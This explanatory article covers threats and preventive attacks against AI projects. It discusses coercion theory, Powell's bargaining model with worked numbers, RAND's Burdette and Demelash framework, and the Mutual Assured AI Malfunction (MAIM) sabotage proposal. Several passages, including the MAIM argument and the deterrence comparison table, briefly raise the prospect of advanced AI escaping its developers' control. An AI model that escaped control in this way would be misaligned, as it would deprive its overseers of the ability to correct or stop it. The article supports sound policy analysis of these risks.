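# Pre-emptive threats against AI development projects: deterrence, escalation and compliance

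## What counts as a pre-emptive threat against an AI project

On 30 November 2026 CNN aired an interview in which Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to strike the AI data centres that American companies are building in the Middle East. Cook reported in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026) that Rezaei made the threat conditional on a new American attack on Iran.

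A pre-emptive threat against an AI project is a declared threat to use force against the project before it reaches some capability. The force might be a cyberattack or a kinetic strike (a physical attack, such as one by missile or drone). Rezaei's threat fits this definition only loosely, because it did not depend on what the AI could do. It still belongs to the subject because it involves the same target buildings and most of the same problems in making a threat believable and deciding how to respond.

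Most of the vocabulary comes from the nuclear age. The economist Thomas Schelling developed much of it in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, and people who write about threats to AI projects have largely adopted it unchanged.

### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

The word "pre-emptive" is slightly misleading here. In strict military usage, a pre-emptive attack is one made because the other side's attack looks imminent, as when Israel attacked Egypt in 1967. A preventive attack is one made to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. The standard example is Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

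If a government learns that a rival's AI system is days away from disabling its air defences and destroys the computers running that system, it is acting pre-emptively. Bombing a half-built data centre because of a model it might produce in two years is preventive, as are most of the attacks that people threaten or propose against AI projects, whatever the speaker calls them. Karl Mueller, a political scientist writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but merely preventive war usually is not. His definition of preventive attack is broad enough to include sabotage and cyberattack as well as missiles.

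### Deterrence and compellence

Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, sets out Schelling's distinction between coercion, which needs the victim to make a choice, and brute force, which does not. Missiles that destroy a data centre end the work there whatever its owner decides, but a threat to destroy it succeeds only if the owner, or somebody with power over the owner, gives way. An intact data centre can therefore be worth more to the threatener than a ruined one, because the threatener loses leverage by destroying it.

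Deterrence is coercion meant to keep someone from starting something. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is coercion meant to make someone stop or undo something already under way. The demand "do not train that model" can be either, depending on whether training, the long computation in which thousands of chips adjust a model to its data, has begun. If a company has a plan but has not started training, the demand is deterrence. The company complies by doing nothing, which it can keep up for years, and the threatener only has to wait. Outsiders may never learn whether the company was frightened or just short of money.

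If the threatener sends the same message six weeks into the training run, it is trying to stop work already under way. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book, that deterring someone from continuing has some of the character of compellence, especially in the timing and in who has to move first. The threatener now needs a deadline. Three months is too long if the run will finish in two, but if the deadline is an hour away, the company may be unable to obey even if it wants to. The threatener may also have to start doing some harm to be believed, and it must be able to tolerate that harm itself for as long as the pressure takes to work. The company must halt an expensive project while its investors and its own government watch, which makes it hard to claim that it was going to stop anyway.

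The demand gets even harder once the training run is over. Training produces a file, so undoing the work means deleting every copy, which an outsider can hardly check.

Leading developers train one model after another and run experiments in between, so they nearly always have work under way that a threat could aim to stop. Most serious threats against them will therefore be closer to compellence than to deterrence. Biddle cites a review of five studies in which the political scientist Alexander Downes found that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. None of those cases involved AI, so the figure is a reason for caution but can't predict how often such threats would work against AI projects.

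A ban on models more capable than any that yet exist comes closer to pure deterrence. It needs a red line, the stated act or capability that would trigger the threatened force, and AI's gradual improvement makes that line harder to set. Schelling described a child who, told to stay out of the water, dips his feet in, then stands, then wades, and is soon nearly out of sight. A developer can do much the same with a series of slightly better models. A precise line makes the threat easier to believe but, as Mueller points out, it also shows the other side exactly how close it can safely come.

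### Denial, punishment, credibility and assurance

A state can deter an attack by denial, which makes the attack unlikely to succeed, or by punishment, which threatens the attacker with harm afterwards. For example, a state that hosts a large data centre can use denial by spreading the computing over several hardened sites, so that no single raid achieves much. It can use punishment by announcing that it will hit something the attacker values in return. Those who threaten an AI project have the same choice. "We will wreck any training run of that size before it finishes" is denial, since the developer's money would buy nothing, whereas "we will close your ports" is punishment. A defender pays for denial up front, in construction, duplicated equipment and lost efficiency. Punishment can draw on armed forces that a state already has, but it works only if the attacker expects the state to use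 them.

That expectation is credibility, the degree to which the target of a threat believes that the threatener would carry it out after a refusal. Credibility gets most of the attention, but a threat also needs assurance, the stated or implied promise that the threatener will spare a target that complies. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" deters only because of the unspoken addition that stopping will prevent the shot. Schelling writes earlier in the same book, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, that the pain has to look contingent on what the victim does. If a company expects a rival government to destroy its chips with missiles no matter what, the company has no reason to halt its training run and some reason to hurry it.

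The more believable a threat is, the less believable is the promise to hold back if the target complies. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *The Art of Coercion*, a study that draws on attempts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. A government that has moved missiles into range and told its public that a rival's AI endangers the nation's survival has made its threat very convincing, but it has also made it hard to imagine that it would leave the data centre standing after a pause of a few months. The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, argues that coercion succeeds only when the threat and the promise are credible at the same time.

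### Who threatens, and whom

Most writers on the subject have in mind a threat from a rival state, usually the United States or China. A coalition of states could also threaten force to uphold a treaty. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the means to halt frontier AI development worldwide, including monitoring and enforcement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superhuman AI soon. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had gone further in TIME magazine in 2023, arguing that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Non-state groups can also make threats, though they usually command less force. A loose movement also struggles to give assurance, because nobody in it can promise that every member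 will stop. Mueller extends his analysis to such groups, and even to AI companies attacking their commercial rivals.

The target may be a company, the state that hosts its buildings, its suppliers, or its staff and investors. These may be in different countries, and the threatener may address its demand to someone else. Wen (2026) reports in the Chinese newspaper Global Times (*伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉*) that Iran's Revolutionary Guards have published a list of possible targets that includes Google, Microsoft and Oracle facilities in Israel and the Gulf. Wen also cites Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, who thinks Rezaei's warning was aimed at Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha as well as Washington, so that the Gulf governments would persuade the Americans not to attack. The demand is therefore addressed to the White House, although the equipment in the Gulf belongs to American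 firms and is hosted by Arab states.

Companies and governments have different things to lose, so they may well respond differently to the same threat. A company has to consider its employees' safety, its insurance, its customers and the money it has already spent. It can move work elsewhere, but it cannot retaliate with force or promise that a competitor won't train the same model. A government can retaliate, and it can order the company to stop or continue, but it also has to consider what other adversaries would conclude if it backed down. A company might therefore want to halt a training run that its government insists on finishing. Conversely, a small host state might want a foreign data centre out of its territory while the owner and the owner's home government want to keep it open.

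How far the two can diverge depends on the country. Mueller describes China's AI effort as more centrally controlled than America's, which is mostly spread across several private firms. Suppliers and staff can also slow a project without its leaders agreeing to anything, for example if a chipmaker turns down an order or an engineer resigns.

### What an AI project is made of

Much of an advanced AI project is heavy industry. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that cool them, connect them and use a great deal of electricity. The computing capacity the chips provide is usually called "compute". The industry measures sites by the power they draw. A three-storey data centre under construction in Vernon, California, in October 2026 was to draw 49.5 megawatts. The site planned near Abu Dhabi, described in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI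 data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), is about a hundred times larger, at 5 gigawatts. Stan reported in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026) that the original plan put all of it on one campus of ten square miles, which the Emirates are now replacing with smaller, hardened, scattered sites.

The rest of the project has very little physical bulk. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, fit on a few storage drives. The project also includes its researchers and engineers, who know which designs work, which training methods fail at scale, and how to keep tens of thousands of chips running together.

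These parts take very different amounts of time to replace. A developer that keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere can have a finished model working again within hours or days, if it has other chips to run it on. Developers also save intermediate versions during training, so an interrupted run need not start from zero. Replacing large numbers of chips generally takes months, or longer when demand is high. Rebuilding a big data centre and its power supply usually takes years. Experienced researchers also take years to train, but they can move, and their knowledge is spread across many people in several companies. These are rough orders of magnitude, and spare or rented capacity would shorten the delays a good deal. They suggest that an attack on buildings would mostly delay a project, and would do much more damage to a project with one site than to one with five.

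Barnett and Scher argue that rivals can probably detect and disrupt frontier projects today because training needs so many chips, but they warn that this could change.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

A common name for the capability that a threat is meant to prevent is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Burdette and Demelash use a similar definition in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kreps and colleagues, in their edited volume, find that most definitions include human-level performance or better, a broad range of tasks, and some autonomy. Mueller also requires that the system be able to improve itself. One government could therefore count a model as AGI while another thinks it falls well short, so "before you reach AGI" is a poor red line.

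Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A country has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is so large that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, could not resist it. AI might bring about such a lead. According to Mueller, enthusiasts think AGI could contribute military and cyber power that nobody could withstand, defences able to stop a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics.

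Experts seriously disagree about whether any of this would cancel nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume, thinks it would not. He argues that a state could never rehearse a disarming first strike under real conditions, and that its opponent could counter better targeting with decoys, random movement and systems cut off from outside networks. Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe, so a government convinced that its rival was about to gain such an advantage might threaten or attack even if Fearon is right.

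### Threats by aim

The aim of a threat decides who is able to satisfy it.

| Aim | What the threatener demands | Who can comply |
|---|---|---|
| To stop AI development | A developer abandons or pauses a project, or stays below a red line | The developer, or a government with power over it |
| To enforce an agreement | A state returns to limits it has accepted | The state that signed, by restraining its developers |
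| To gain leverage in another quarrel | Something unrelated to AI, such as calling off an attack | The government in the quarrel |

Rezaei's threat clearly used AI data centers as leverage to keep the United States from restarting a war. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him telling CNN, ["This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers."] A company that stopped all its AI research would not have met his terms.

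Other cases are harder to classify. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed order in which states restrain each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, looks like an attempt to stop development, but *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay that argues for mutual restraint and assurance instead, describes it as great powers threatening attack to enforce controls on AI. Whether that counts as enforcing an agreement depends on whether the target ever accepted the controls. Aims can also be mixed. Mueller gives the example of a war over Taiwan, in which China or the United States might threaten the other's AI sector to extract concessions, or strike it to weaken the enemy's economy and armed forces. A company whose data centre was at risk might be unable to tell which aim its attacker had, and so whether anything it did would keep the building safe.

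## Why a state might threaten or attack a rival's AI project

A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project is usually worried about the future rather than the present. It might fight even if the rival is no stronger than it was last year and the rival's leaders offer sincere assurances. Political scientists developed a fairly precise explanation for this long before anyone proposed bombing data centres.

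### Preventive war as a commitment problem

Because war destroys lives and property, two states that could foresee its likely result would both do better to agree on something close to that result. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach such a bargain. They may have private information about their strength and resolve, and a reason to bluff about it. They may also be unable to commit to a bargain, because no court or police force can make states keep one that no longer suits them.

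AI could make both problems worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could go to war each believing it would probably win. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the bigger danger.

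A commitment problem can lead a state to attack a rival's AI project. Suppose that state A is stronger today, but state B's AI project will make B much stronger next year. To keep A from attacking, B has to offer A at least as much, over the years, as A could secure by fighting now. B can hand over some of this today and promise the rest, but next year it will be strong enough to break the promise. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that if the shift in power is large and fast enough, B is certain to want to break it. A foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage. This can happen even if B is not aggressive and makes its promise sincerely.

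Powell finds the same basic mechanism behind preventive war, pre-emptive attacks driven by the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things that confer bargaining power. An advanced AI project might well confer such power. A rival that halts its project will be weaker in every later negotiation, so it may refuse a demand to halt even when stopping would cost it little money.

### When fighting now pays

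A simplified version of Powell's model puts this into numbers. Two states divide a prize, such as territory, trade or influence, worth 1 in every period, say a year. W is what the declining state gets per period if it fights now, which is its chance of winning minus the cost of the war. L is what it can expect per period once its rival has grown. d is the weight it puts on the future, so if d is 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90 percent of the same gain today.

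Receiving 1 in every period forever is worth 1/(1 − d) today, so fighting now is worth W/(1 − d). If the declining state keeps the peace, the most it can get this period is the whole prize, because its rival has nothing more to give. From next period on it gets L, which is worth dL/(1 − d) today. It therefore does better to fight if

W/(1 − d) > 1 + dL/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and moving the L term across gives

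W − dL > 1 − d.

The left side is what the declining state loses by waiting, and the right side is the most its rival can give it today in return for waiting.

Suppose, for illustration, that the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.6 to 0.2 in a single period, war lowers its payoff by 0.1, and d is 0.9. W is then 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. After the shift, the state could still get 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting, and its rival has no need to offer more than that, so L is 0.1. The left side is 0.5 − (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.41 and the right side is 0.1, so the state does better by fighting. In total, fighting is worth 5 to the state, while the best peace on offer is worth 1.9.

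The result depends heavily on how quickly the chance of winning falls. Suppose it falls by the same total amount, but in eight equal yearly steps. After the first step, the declining state could still secure 0.45 a period by fighting. The left side is now 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095, just under 0.1, and it shrinks with each later step. The rival can therefore avoid war every year by making concessions, though in the first year it would have to give up 95 percent of the prize.

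Nobody can be sure that a rival's AI project will cause the shift. Suppose it does so with probability q, and that otherwise the declining state keeps its 0.5. On average L is then 0.5 − 0.4q, and the declining state does better by going to war once q is above about 14 percent. That threshold is low, but it assumes that the rival keeps everything the two sides gain by avoiding war. If they split the gain evenly, the declining state has more to lose by fighting and the threshold rises to about 39 percent.

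War can also do too much harm to be worthwhile. If the harm to the state is 0.55, as it might be in a nuclear war, W falls to 0.05. Even if the state expects to get nothing later, so that L is zero, the left side is only 0.05, and war is not worthwhile however large or certain the shift. However, an L of zero means that the state loses everything in dispute but survives. Leaders who expect to be destroyed would set L below zero. If they set it at −0.1, the left side is 0.14, and even this war looks worthwhile to them.

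The model also assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently. A raid on data centres would mostly cause delay, so its W is lower than that of a war that permanently disarms the other side. The model further assumes that leaders will trade anything if offered enough in return. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the reasons for war during rapid AI progress, lists national pride as another obstacle, since leaders may refuse to trade away sovereignty even when international coordination requires it.

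### Threats and promises as ways out

A state that would gain from war has good reason to try a threat first. In the example with the sudden shift, if the rival halts its project, the declining state keeps its 0.6 chance of winning, L stays at 0.5, and the left side drops to 0.05, so the state no longer gains from war. It gets what it wanted without fighting, provided it can see that the project has stopped.

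The rival could instead try to make its promises believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could commit itself not to abuse a decisive strategic advantage over its adversaries. The paper concludes that this would be hard, though perhaps feasible, if adversaries were very confident that the United States would both gain such an advantage and abuse it. The paper considers it more realistic that they would be quite unsure, in which case restraint might keep them from becoming afraid enough to attack.

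In the made-up example, war is easier to prevent when the shift in power is uncertain. If the shift is certain, the rising state must credibly promise its rival about 0.44 per period to prevent war, nearly as much as the 0.5 the rival could get by fighting. If the chance of the shift is one in five, a promise of 0.22 is enough. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help states make binding commitments, which would weaken this mechanism. That help might come too late, because the danger of war comes before the AGI exists.

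### Burdette and Demelash's framework

The most direct study of the question is a 2025 working paper by Burdette and Demelash for the research organisation RAND, which also appeared in revised form as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They ask what would follow politically if AGI arrived and changed the balance of power, but do not address whether this will happen.

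Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes in full. (Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes the newsletter of that name.) They are:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well the available preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- how far leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

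The last of these includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without fighting. In the bargaining model, the effectiveness and cost of an attack determine W, while the expected shift and the rival's expected behaviour determine L. A state that trusts a rising power to leave it alone has a high L and little reason to fight. Such trust presumably explains why Britain has not threatened to attack American laboratories.

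Burdette and Demelash argue that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first mover. Clark says the danger grows when leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that the technology is as important as its developers say. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, rivals have more time to catch up and less reason to attack, as in the eight-step example.

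Advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI might become may make leaders readier to attack, but keeping quiet leaves those leaders unprepared. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival, but he admits that the American government has little influence over how AGI is portrayed. Companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to oversell it.

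Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios in which preventive pressure might lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works, and it may have better means of attack than anyone else. A state that is behind has more to fear, but it would have to start a war with a stronger opponent over a machine that might fail. These are plausible reasons for the finding, but they depend on AGI delivering a military advantage quickly. If the first state to build AGI needs years to turn it into usable weapons, its rival may well have its own AGI by then.

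According to the two authors, leaders might still "roll the iron dice" if they believed that AGI will shift power decisively and irrevocably, that the shift will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force can prevent it, and that the fighting won't grow into a general war just as fatal. A government could hold any one of these beliefs, but it would be unusual for it to hold all four, which is probably the best argument for the low absolute estimate.

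A potential target can make it harder for a rival to believe that force would work. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base a whole strategy on such resilience and prioritise it over winning the race or slowing it down.

### Does racing invite attack?

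People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually argue that its first owner would gain a decisive military advantage, so Washington can't let Beijing get there first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept these premises for the sake of argument. They reason that if superintelligence would let its owner neutralise other countries' nuclear deterrents, and governments understand this, then China and Russia would rationally see an American project as a threat to their survival and have as strong a reason to stop it as Washington has to finish it.

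Katzke and Futerman argue that an adversary might attack the United States despite the risk of nuclear retaliation, because it might expect a limited attack to stay limited if both sides want to avoid a nuclear exchange. The attacker could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and having these milder options might make an attack more likely. In terms of the bargaining model, leaders may plan for a war that costs 0.1 rather than 0.55. Katzke and Futerman offer little evidence that leaders would think this way. They cite a wargame of the AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict, and the importance that Chinese strategists attach to mutual vulnerability.

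Katzke and Futerman also disagree with the bargaining model about slow change. In the model, a gradual decline is safer because the rising state can keep compensating its rival. They note that a country pulling ahead gradually would give its rivals plenty of warning and time to interfere. Both points can be true, because slow progress gives rivals more opportunity to attack but less reason to. A sudden leap gives them a very strong reason but perhaps only weeks to act. The most dangerous case is a sudden leap that everybody can see coming.

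The United States will lose its AI lead if China can steal American research and keep pace. But security good enough to stop the theft would take away China's easiest way of keeping up, and China may then consider force. Very tight security would also tend to concentrate the work in fewer places, which makes it easier to destroy in one attack.

Katzke and Futerman think the United States could race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of great-power war under only three conditions, and they doubt all of them. The first is that its nuclear-armed rivals don't understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no one to race against. The second is that the United States hides its progress, but a project of that size uses too much electricity and equipment to stay secret. The third is that China thinks its own chances of winning the race are good enough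 that it would rather not risk a war, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no spare time to make its system safe.

They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. It is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, both states get 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11 percent likely to do so.

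That encouraging figure follows from the assumption that winning is barely better than losing together. If racing alone were worth 9, each state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would not race, and above 10 the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman justify the low payoff by arguing that the winner would face a high risk of war, of losing control of its own AI, and of giving a few people enough power to end democracy at home. Someone who thinks those dangers are manageable would assign winning a higher payoff.

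### Would AGI cancel nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon rejects a premise Katzke and Futerman took from advocates of racing. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI could undo the effects of nuclear weapons only by enabling either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence against nuclear attack would be even harder to achieve. An opponent whose missiles can't get through could, for example, smuggle nuclear weapons into the country in advance or release them from underwater vehicles near ports. Russia has developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defence. Fearon concedes that an AI able to control the minds of foreign leaders would overcome all these obstacles. But he complains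 that people who assume AGI could have any power that physics permits can no longer discuss policy sensibly, because the only rational response would be to destroy all AGI work everywhere, by force if necessary.

If Fearon is right, then even if AGI made America several times richer than China, America still couldn't conquer China or dictate to it on vital matters. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one. In the bargaining model, nuclear weapons therefore discourage preventive war both by making it more destructive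 to fight now and by limiting how far the state that is falling behind can decline later.

Fearon also expects delays between an AI's ideas and their military use, because it takes time to build factories and retrain troops. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly finds that first-mover advantages are easy to overstate, because armed forces adapt to one another and decisive victories over great powers are rare. But it adds that this view can calm policymakers only if they share it.

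Mueller makes the same objection to Fearon and gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling much the same if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a long period before AGI arrives, when each side is unsure what the other has, so she thinks faster and more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage, also a contributor, disagrees because he expects speed to make everybody careless.

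Fearon's argument is strong on what AGI could do to a well-prepared nuclear force, and it gives leaders a good reason not to attack, but they may not be persuaded. Fearon allows that AI might slightly improve a first strike's odds of success. He doubts that this would tempt anyone into a premeditated attack, but thinks it could add to the fear on both sides in a crisis that had already begun. On his account, then, the most likely route to war is a dispute over something else in which AI makes each side quicker to attack.

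### Why China might follow or steal instead

Mueller thinks the leaders of China, which American writers usually picture as the attacker, may have no interest in preventive action at all. They could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy what works, and rely on China being better at putting the technology to use. An attack would then damage the research they hoped to copy, so spying would be a much higher priority. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI that belonged to a private American company, in which case they would have little reason to start a war over it.

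Following and stealing both raise L with a small fraction of the harm and expense of a war, so they appeal even to a seriously alarmed government. They work only as long as a follower can catch up. If AI systems began improving themselves so fast that a six-month lead became permanent, or if American security improved enough to keep spies out, China would have to reconsider relying on them. Efforts to protect American secrets may therefore conflict with efforts to keep the peace.

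### Rendall and colleagues' assessment

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give several reasons to doubt that fear of AI will cause a preventive war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and tend to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to end a rival's programme. Physical strikes could do more, but the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. A warehouse full of computers looks less threatening in a satellite photograph than a missile base does.

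They don't rule such a war out. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if the alternative were a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. This would be especially likely if the rival's leading systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, a cycle in which AI improves AI faster and faster. They suggest that this cycle may already be in its early stages, since AI engineering now depends so much on AI coding agents. If so, the disbelief that they consider a source of safety may not last long.

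They reply to Fearon that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, which is close to what Fearon concedes. They also object to his doubts about whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence. They argue that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine, and that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This second argument shows that Fearon can't be certain, but it gives no reason to think that a disarming strike is likely, and no way for a worried government to tell when the danger has become real enough to fight over.

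Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status could already bring China and the United States to war. An AI race would give both countries more reason to fight over the island, so an attack on AI projects seems more likely during a Taiwan crisis than when there is no crisis.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether there is a race to superintelligence. China does not clearly speak or act in public as though it were racing, and neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Washington has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, even allowing Nvidia's H200 to go to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it expected to fight China. Rendall and colleagues trace the story of a race mainly to American sources, including technology companies that benefit from it,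 and warn that China may feel compelled to start racing if the story becomes widely accepted.

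## The proposal to restrain AI projects by mutual threats of sabotage

Governments that fear a rival's AI project might do less damage if they announced in advance what would make them attack it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy around this idea in their March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time headed Scale AI, which supplies training data. They named their proposed arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

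### The argument and its ladder

The argument runs as follows:

1. A state with a large enough lead in AI would threaten its rivals' survival.
2. The rivals can see the project that is producing the lead.
3. They can disable it.
4. Each side knows this about the other.
5. Each side therefore holds back, since a dash for superintelligence would only bring on the sabotage.

The first step covers two dangers. A state that controls a superintelligence might dominate everyone else, and a state that loses control of one might get everyone killed. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the risk of losing control would alarm even a country's allies.

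On the paper's escalation ladder, a worried state begins with espionage, then moves on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, kinetic strikes on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that such a ladder gives the target a chance to back down at each rung and lets the attacker find out whether the milder methods were enough.

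Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep a limited attack from turning into a general war. They recommend that states declare their escalation ladders beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of an invasion. They want data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. They want governments to be more open about their AI projects, for example by allowing inspections and letting others verify where their chips are.

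Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, even though governments have a strong reason to protect such expensive assets. Delaney goes further in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, arguing that someone who wanted MAIM to work would advise American companies against the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals that can spy on a project and disrupt it with cyberattacks have less need of missiles. Burdette and Demelash recommend nearly the opposite, as do Frelinger and Mueller, who want AI projects to be able to survive an attack.

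### Prediction and recommendation

The original paper can easily leave readers unsure whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter statement of the idea, predicts that MAIM will become the "default regime" and then explains what the United States must make clear for it to work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain about this ambiguity and analyse only the prediction. In the comments on their article, a defender of the paper conceded that the paper could have been clearer, and separated the two claims. The factual claim is that states can already watch and cripple each other's large AI projects and have reasons to do so. The recommendation is that they should preserve this mutual vulnerability as the technology changes.

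*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), warns that under MAIM, states might attack too early because of bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, because poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards hasty attacks with or without MAIM. They argue that declared escalation ladders and inspections would make such attacks less likely.

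That is a good reply if states would attack even without a public doctrine of sabotage, but if they would not, the doctrine adds a new danger. Mazarr returned to the subject in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and found that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking this way yet. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model.

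### Would a rival's lead be frightening enough?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest. Like Mueller, they think China might steal the leading model, and like Fearon, they think nuclear deterrence could survive. They also say AI may keep improving at a manageable pace, as it did from 2022 to 2025, when China was only about six months behind.

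Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a six-month gap could widen quickly once AI systems do AI research by themselves. If research went ten times faster, a rival six months behind would be missing what used to be five years of progress. This assumes that the rival can't also speed up or steal the results.

The fear of losing control of AI doesn't depend on anyone's view of nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that explosively fast progress in AI would make it less likely that any state controlled the result. That gives other states less reason to fear domination and more reason to fear the project itself. But a government that threatened force on these grounds while running a similar project at home would have trouble justifying the threat. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also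 accept limits on its own.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, and find that AI clearly fails four of them and may fail the other three. The table compares their verdicts with Hendrycks and Khoja's position on each.

| Condition for nuclear deterrence | AI, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Hendrycks and Khoja's position |
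|---|---|---|
| A clear red line, namely a nuclear attack | Fails: no step in AI development is as unmistakable | Fully automated AI research is a usable line, and vague lines can deter too |
| Victims can see the attack coming | Fails: a project may be out of sight, and outsiders can't easily judge its danger | Spies watch rival projects anyway, and states can add inspections |
| Victims know who attacked | Fails: AI could imitate another country's methods | The risk of sabotage deters whoever is behind it |
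| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Uncertain: nobody knows what future AI attacks could do | MAIM does not rely on retaliation |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Uncertain: developers can rebuild or move | Big data centres are vulnerable, and protecting them takes time and money |
| Owners are unlikely to lose control of the weapons | Uncertain: advanced AI might escape control | This gives even allies a reason to worry about a project |
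| Everyone understands all of this | Fails so far | Security analysts will see the stakes, and norms will adapt |

Hendrycks and Khoja think the comparison with MAD is mostly irrelevant. MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages a project because it sees the project as an imminent threat. They liken this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and add that MAD itself has lasted despite considerable strain on its assumptions.

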